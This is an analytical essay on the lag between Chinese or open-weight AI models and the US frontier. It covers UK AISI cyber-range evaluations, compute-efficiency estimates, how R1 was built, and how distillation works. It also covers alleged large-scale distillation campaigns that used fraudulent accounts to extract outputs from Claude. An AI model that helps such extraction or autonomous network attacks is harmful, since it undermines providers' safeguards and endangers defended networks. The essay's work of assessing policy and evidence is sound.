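Since 2023, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It matches each open-weight model with an earlier closed model of similar performance and counts the time between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

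The lower end comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. They range from problems for people with little security knowledge to ones that normally require ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the lag at 4.3 months in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). On the tasks that both models solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

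On these tasks, UK AISI finds DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Clark places it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 based on the same results. This one model therefore trails by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, about five on UK AISI's short tasks, and eight on CAISI's broader set.

The upper end of UK AISI's estimate comes from "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks where a model has to complete a whole attack on its own. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skills or because it loses track of a long task. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

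### One simulated attack over time

Results on one of these ranges, "The Last Ones", can be compared over several months. The range simulates a company network of about 20 computers, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model gets ten runs, with a limit on how much text it may process in each.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber test, doing so in three of its ten runs. In June, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten runs. The lag between Mythos Preview's first success and Kimi K3's was about three months.

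That figure understates how far behind the Chinese model was. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, and the best two had done so in six and seven of ten runs. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. If the lag is measured by how long a follower takes to succeed in most of its runs, it had not yet ended in July, so its length was still unknown.

Ten runs are also too few to tell similar models apart. If Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 were equally likely to finish a run, their four finishes in 20 runs would still split at least as unevenly as three to one more than half the time. The best closed model beat Kimi K3 by seven finishes to one, and equally capable models would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time, so Kimi K3 probably does trail that model.

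How much a model's reliability matters depends on whether it can retry freely. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs, and a 95% chance in 29. On a simulated network, retries take only computing time, but on a real one, a failed attempt may alert defenders. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for triggering alarms and has a route to the goal deliberately built in, so even seven successes in ten runs don't show that a model could defeat a well-defended company's security.

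On a separate benchmark of 41 harder security tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe level, which the American models reached on 20 tasks. The gap is much wider than on general benchmarks, where the commentator scaling01 put Kimi K3's calendar lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. A model can therefore be close to the frontier on average but far behind in a field of military importance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model may have learned general skills from Claude's answers, which contain little advanced security work because Anthropic blocks such requests. But the assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability rests on this single benchmark.

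### A gap of 3% or a lag of nine months

In early October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, reported that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The comparison uses LiveBench, a general benchmark on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Less than eight weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described a lag of up to nine months. The two reports conflict less than they seem to.

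The percentage gap between two models' scores shrinks as both approach the maximum, which can make a follower seem to have almost caught up when it is as far behind as ever. Suppose a follower always stays 8 points behind the leader on ECI, and both take the benchmark from the earlier example, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. When the follower is at 150, it scores 50% and the leader 83%, so the follower's score is 40% lower. When the follower reaches 160, the scores are 88% and 97%, and its score is about 10% lower. At 170, they are 98.2% and 99.6%, and its score is little more than 1% lower.

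LiveBench scores in the low 80s still leave some room for improvement, so DeepSeek probably did gain ground on that test. But the top scores are so close that DeepSeek's model ranked sixth while trailing Anthropic's best by only 2.3 points, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. CAISI's results for V4 Pro also show that a model can nearly tie on one set of tests and trail far behind on another, especially when the second set includes unpublished tasks.

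In late November Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47. Calculated the way Bloomberg did, that is a gap of 28%. The difference from Bloomberg's 3% is partly due to timing, because Bloomberg's report followed a DeepSeek release and the November figures followed Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the benchmarks it added. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show how much the gap had grown since October.

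The nine-month figure from Tom's Hardware is a forecast. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and assumes that Chinese developers will be slowed by new limits on chip rental and on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The newest measured lag in the article is Epoch's, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article adds that Fable 5.2 has probably widened the gap since then. The gap in points has almost certainly grown, but a new American model doesn't increase the lag in months on the day it appears.

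### Whether the lag is growing

Estimates that track the same kind of model over time disagree on whether the gap is growing. On the ECI, the average open-weight lag rose from three months in the period to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, it fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on other organisations' data and described a gap that had narrowed over two years to 4–8 months. In June 2026, a senior UK AISI official gave a figure of 5–7 months (Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). CAISI's trend lines show a fairly constant American lead of about eight months. Most of these changes are smaller than the differences between the methods' estimates.

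Over a longer period the lag in months has clearly fallen, from 14 in May 2024 to roughly half that, but the capability gap has hardly changed. In Epoch's data, Yi-34B, a leading Chinese model in November 2023, was 8.6 points below GPT-4. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. The frontier used to advance by about 6 points a year, so a gap of 8.6 points represented 17 months of progress. It now advances by about 14 points a year, so the same gap represents about seven months. Chinese developers have roughly doubled their pace too, or they would have fallen much further behind.

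The gap in points has neither shrunk, as it should have if Chinese developers were steadily catching up, nor grown, as it should have if the American lead were compounding. In December 2026 Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, observed that evaluations had kept showing China months behind while commentators kept describing it as catching up or about to win. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian attributes the mismatch to people who conflate the capability of models with China's supply of electricity, engineers and data, or who mistake the government's ambitions for achievements.

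The most recent evidence suggests the lag may be growing. Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months, which is longer than both Epoch's four-month average for early 2026 and scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 in July. However, the GLM-5.3 estimate compares just two models, while the four-month average uses the lenient test and covers every day of a five-month period. Under the strict test that average was six months, so the lag may have grown by only a few weeks, or not at all.

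## How followers reach a capability already shown

Since 2023 the best Chinese models have improved about as fast as the best American ones, although Chinese developers have much less compute. One reason is that matching an existing capability takes fewer resources than reaching it first. The follower knows the capability is achievable and can often find out how the leader achieved it, and the compute needed to match it falls every year.

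### What the leader pays for and the follower doesn't

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to training the models it released or running them for customers. Many experiments fail, and the leader pays for those too. Once it releases a model with a new ability, its rivals know that at least one approach works, and any hint about which one lets them skip part of the search. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mentions this "proof-of-concept effect" in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study of training costs. The saving is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish their failures.

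Followers can learn some methods in detail from papers, and people who change employers can bring what the papers leave out. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* notes, for example, that Yao Shunyu was a researcher at OpenAI before he became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. Such moves are public, but outsiders usually don't learn how much useful knowledge goes with them.

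### How fast the required compute falls

Better algorithms and better training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) provides the standard estimate, that the compute needed halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of a little under three each year, usually rounded to three. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

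Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used an early version of the ECI to get a newer estimate. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They found k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in one generation share a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed C fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

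This estimate depends heavily on k, which they could calculate from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall per year, while the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold fall. Their full range is 1 to 50. They also left out models known to be distilled. That makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier, but it excludes one of the main ways followers save compute.

Scher measured catching up more directly. He set thresholds five points apart on the Artificial Analysis index. For each threshold, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. It fell 16-fold per year for the median threshold, and almost 60-fold in an average weighted by his own judgement. His data run from 2023 to 2025 and include distilled models and the training that follows pre-training.

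Results for single thresholds range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, because some of the lines go through only two or three models. A commenter suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their level of capability, had inflated the numbers. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute every time they answer. Scher guesses 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

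Most other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author thinks better data accounts for much of the fall, including data written by stronger models.

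The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A leader wants to know how much further it can get with the same compute, and it has no stronger model to learn from. A follower wants to know how little compute it needs to reach, by any means, a level somebody else has already reached. Scher's measure fits the follower's question better, even though his numbers are the least stable. But it counts only the compute used to train the final model, so it leaves out the compute used for any larger model that wrote the training data.

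A follower with very little compute may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the modern transformer design with the older LSTM network. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in tiny training runs and 26-fold in runs with 30 times as much compute. The paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and one other innovation that also helps more in larger runs. However, it extrapolates from experiments far smaller than any commercial training run.

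### What a follower pays a year later

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. According to the Epoch estimate that Scher uses, its training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The base model behind R1 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, and DeepSeek spent about $6 million on it. At the same price per operation, V3.2-Exp would have cost about $7 million. The table shows what a follower would pay to match it a year later under each estimate. The last column shows how long a developer with only $700,000 would have to wait.

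| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Cost after one year | Wait until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | $2.3 million | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | $1.2 million | 15 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | $440,000 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | $120,000 | 7 months |

Scher predicted a 20-fold fall for this model by September 2026. A commenter who considered his method unreliable predicted a fall of about 13-fold, so they disagreed more about the method than about this case.

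Alibaba's Qwen models provide a simpler check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, in the upper part of Scher's range. But the newer model writes much longer answers, and Scher found that it costs more to use, which offsets part of the saving in training.

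All these sums cover only the final training run. They leave out salaries, data, failed experiments and the chips needed to serve customers, so $1.2 million would not pay for a competitor to DeepSeek.

### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1, its first reasoning models. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. But it did not publish the details of its method, and it hid the models' full reasoning from users. The finished o1 reached ChatGPT users on 5 December and outside developers on 17 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the finished model first appeared.

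DeepSeek already had two of the ingredients: a strong base model, V3, and an efficient reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had published early in 2024, months before o1. The 130 days therefore don't measure how long it would take to catch up from nothing.

DeepSeek still had to find out how to turn these ingredients into a reasoning model. In the account that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives, it first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether each was correct and in the right format. GRPO then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

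advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

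On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being shown examples. DeepSeek also reports that it did not use another neural network to evaluate the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

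R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages, again starting from the V3 base model:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and another model had rewritten in a readable style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
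3. It had the resulting model write many new solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and trained on the whole set.
4. It finished with a shorter round of reinforcement learning for both reasoning and general helpfulness.

The table compares the result with o1 and with V3, the model DeepSeek had before it added reasoning.

| Benchmark | Field | o1 | R1 | V3 |
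|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% | 39.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% | 90.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% | 36.2% |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2,061 | 2,029 | 1,134 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 48.9% | 49.2% | 42.0% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 61.7% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 75.7% | 71.5% | 59.1% |
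| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 47.0% | 30.1% | 24.9% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where reinforcement learning works best because a program can check the answers. It remained well behind in factual recall, which depends more on the base model's training data. The common claim that R1 caught up with o1 is therefore true only of the skill that made o1 new, and R1 was still 3 points behind on the ECI. DeepSeek ran the mathematics, programming and recall tests itself, and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from China.

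The three training steps that DeepSeek lists for R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million, compared with tens of millions for rival models.

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers generated by those models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, couldn't rule out copying. But other laboratories had tried R1's training recipe, and their results suggested to him that it worked well enough without copying.

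DeepSeek helped everyone else, including the leaders, by publishing its recipe for R1. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models might owe something to R1.

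### Followers that fell back

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, almost took the lead in July 2025 with Grok 4. It seems to have made up for less efficient methods with a great deal of compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. A company that buys its way to the frontier has to keep paying more than its rivals until its methods improve. A year after Grok 4, xAI was well behind again.

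Meta's decline started earlier. Its Llama 3.1 405B had nearly matched GPT-4o, but in December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 replaced it as the best open-weight base model. V3 used a tenth of the compute, thanks to design changes that Epoch AI describes. Meta's next generation, Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not restore its position.

Meta lost ground to DeepSeek, and a shortage of chips can't explain why. Meta could also read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, so access to a rival's methods was not enough to keep up. Country averages don't show such failures because they compare the leader with whichever follower is best at the time. If Meta falls back but DeepSeek or Moonshot takes its place, the measured lag of open-weight models hardly changes. It is therefore fairly safe to expect some follower to stay close, but much less safe to expect it of any particular company.

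### What open weights pass on

A follower that downloads an open-weight model gets its current abilities at once. It can study the design, continue the training on its own data, and have the model write as much training material as its chips allow, with no supplier to cut it off. DeepSeek built a set of smaller reasoning models from open-weight models released by Alibaba and Meta.

The weights don't show how to make a better model, because they come without the training data, the practice problems and automatic checkers for reinforcement learning, or the results of failed experiments. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method at length, but it did not publish its training data. A company that only downloads models therefore advances only when somebody else releases a better one.

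The follower also needs enough hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, just storing them takes 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company or a government can afford that, but most individuals can't. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year.

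This route would narrow if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models. Alibaba already withholds some of its stronger ones, but Moonshot released the weights of K3, the largest recent flagship model from any Chinese developer. Shen describes China as increasingly committed to openness. Up to the summer of 2026, Alibaba looked more like an exception than the start of a general move away from openness. But openness is a business decision, and a company that reached the frontier would have more to gain from charging for access.

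### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Language models produce text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and give every possible next token a probability. In classic distillation, the student adjusts its own probabilities to match the teacher's by minimising

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student),

where the sum covers all possible next tokens. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60% and "physician" 30%, the student learns that both words fit, and roughly how well. A single written answer would have shown it only one of them. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute, Epoch AI reports.

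Open weights give a follower all of these probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models seldom provide them in full. The follower can still collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to reproduce them. The student learns less from each word this way, but the follower needs only an ordinary customer account.

Early attempts at this second method were disappointing. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained small open-weight models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's. But targeted tests showed that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and had closed little of the gap with it, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

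Distillation from R1 gave much better results. DeepSeek trained six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples from the third stage of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these models reasoned better than the versions their original developers had tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, but the distilled model of the same size did better.

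The examples probably explain much of the difference from 2023. Most contained a complete chain of reasoning leading to a correct answer, so the student could practise the method as well as the style. The subjects were also narrow. About three quarters of the examples were mathematics or code, where DeepSeek could check the answers, and the reported tests were mostly in the same fields. Hiding a model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, withholds the most useful part of this material.

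Distillation on this scale takes very little money or compute. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Creating them cost about $10,000 in chip time. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on the examples three times takes less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. But the follower must already have a good base model, and someone else must have paid for the teacher.

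### Whether a student can pass its teacher

DeepSeek trained R1 partly on answers from R1-Zero, and its intermediate results show the effects of this copying. After the first stage, in which the new model learned from a few thousand rewritten R1-Zero answers, it scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for the base model and 77.9% for R1-Zero. It was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions (72% against 47%) but worse at recalling facts (18% against 30%).

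Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and the last two stages raised it to 79.8%, slightly above the teacher, R1-Zero. The finished R1 was also far better at contest programming, with a Codeforces rating of 2,029 against 1,444. But it scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA-Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics competition, where it got 79% against 88%. A student can pass its teacher in some skills if it then learns from its own attempts. This was a favourable case, because the two models shared a base model and the same company controlled both.

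Training only on the teacher's correct answers also helps. If a teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of four, the follower can still get a correct solution by sampling often enough and discarding the failures. The follower's model then learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. But the follower needs a way to recognise a correct answer, which is much easier in mathematics than in military planning.

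Imitation alone does not raise the highest level of capability that anyone has reached. Epoch AI argues that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level with less compute but does not make a higher one possible. Likewise, in Gan's model of catching up, a follower that does no research of its own keeps narrowing the gap but never closes it.

Kimi K3 shows how uneven a follower's abilities can be, whatever mixture of copying and research produced them. In July 2026 it ranked first for website code in a comparison based on human preferences, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Similarly, the student models of 2023 did better with human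 raters than on difficult tests. The pattern is only weak evidence about distillation, because Moonshot's own choices about what to train for could also have produced it.

### The compute limit

Chinese developers name compute as their main constraint. The Decoder reports that company leaders at a conference in Beijing in early 2026 said American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger, which forced them to concentrate their resources on current projects. That leaves less for the experiments that could produce a lead. Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu thought China could catch up in that time, but he considered the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical hurdle.

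These speakers compete for chips and state support, so they had reasons to stress the shortage, but their claim fits the other evidence. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia's H800 chips, which US export controls have barred from sale to China since 2023.

A rough calculation gives the delay such a shortage should cause. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, the leader's "effective compute", which combines the two, grows 30-fold a year. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about eight months behind, because effective compute grows tenfold in that time. With a hundredth of the compute, it would be about 16 months behind.

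The average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023 is close to the lower figure. Chinese developers could be doing better than their total compute suggests because they put a larger share of it into a few big training runs, or because they learn a lot from the leaders. The calculation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it assumes that methods spread instantly.

Restricting followers' compute may delay them less than one might expect. Each doubling of the leader's compute advantage would add only about two and a half months to the lag, as long as both sides' compute keeps growing at the same rate. If the follower's compute stopped growing, the lag would lengthen every month, and the follower would depend on better methods and whatever it could learn from the leader.

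## Reported distillation campaigns and thefts

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have made up for their shortage of chips partly by distilling American models without permission. Stealing the leader's weights or trade secrets goes further than distillation. There is now a lot of public evidence about distillation, though nearly all of it comes from the accusers. There is very little public evidence about theft.

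### Who has accused whom

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free iPhone app. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI investigated.

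In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer). That month, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack", as quoted in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, The Decoder reports.

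The US government made its fullest accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy rather than just a supplement to it.

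Two days later Anthropic published its own figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The daily averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
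| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals add up to about 190 million, but they cover such different periods that they are a poor guide to who collected the most. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a service to collect such records, but gave no count for either.

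These are large numbers of exchanges for distillation. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn six open-weight models into good reasoners, and Alibaba's alleged total is about 190 times that. But not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

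Some companies also used Claude for AI research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build training infrastructure and study new model designs, and SenseTime used it to write distillation software and monitor training runs. This research help could matter more in the long run than the copied answers. If a leader's AI speeds up research and the leader sells access to it, followers can buy some of the same speed-up. To keep the whole benefit, a leader has to withhold its best model and lose revenue. Withholding seems to protect against distillation, since Anthropic has seen no attempts on its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

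### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence". It has published counts, dates and descriptions of what each company was after. But the attributions rest on account data that only Anthropic holds, so outsiders can't check them.

The agencies' advisory covers models from more American companies, but some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, more than six months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, and the agencies may have meant the updates. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek built the original R1, which caught up with o1. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it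 leaves out the cost of distilled data. That criticism is fair for any such figure, but the agencies don't say how much the data cost.

The claim about Kimi K3 has a similar weakness. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had 37 days to collect answers from Fable 5 and train on them, which is enough to influence the last stages of training but not the long pre-training run. Anthropic itself says Moonshot sent most of its requests to Opus models. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Both companies could be partly right, because architecture mainly affects pre-training and distillation mainly affects later training.

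China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day, saying it had no basis in fact or law. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its story published by Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

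The charge of double standards has some merit. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic sells access to Claude under terms that forbid this kind of copying and does not sell to China. The Thinking Machines example therefore supports the ministry's point about distillation but does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

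It is less clear whether unauthorised distillation is illegal. Caixin Global (2026), in an AI-generated summary of its reporting, quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who thinks American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. In its policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which also suggests that the law is unclear.

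The accusers have a lot to gain from being believed. Chinese open-weight models compete with theirs at much lower prices, and Anthropic wants tighter chip controls as well as action against distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has held its position on chips consistently. Companies on the other side have interests too. In July the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, and Meta soon afterwards released an open-weight model trained partly by distillation.

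Large-scale collection probably took place. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each saw it on their own systems, and the ministry spent much of its reply defending the practice. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, has much less evidence behind it. The published figures measure how much data the companies took, but nobody has published how much it improved their models. Finding out would require training the same model with and without the data. The Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of this benefit as the core question, and outsiders still can't answer it with any precision.

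### Two restrictions at once

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government made it harder for Chinese developers to distil models and rent chips. If Chinese progress then slowed, the slowdown might indicate how much it had depended on American help.

Anthropic announced in October that new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as "early evidence". The figure refers to the rate at which distillers extract tokens of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

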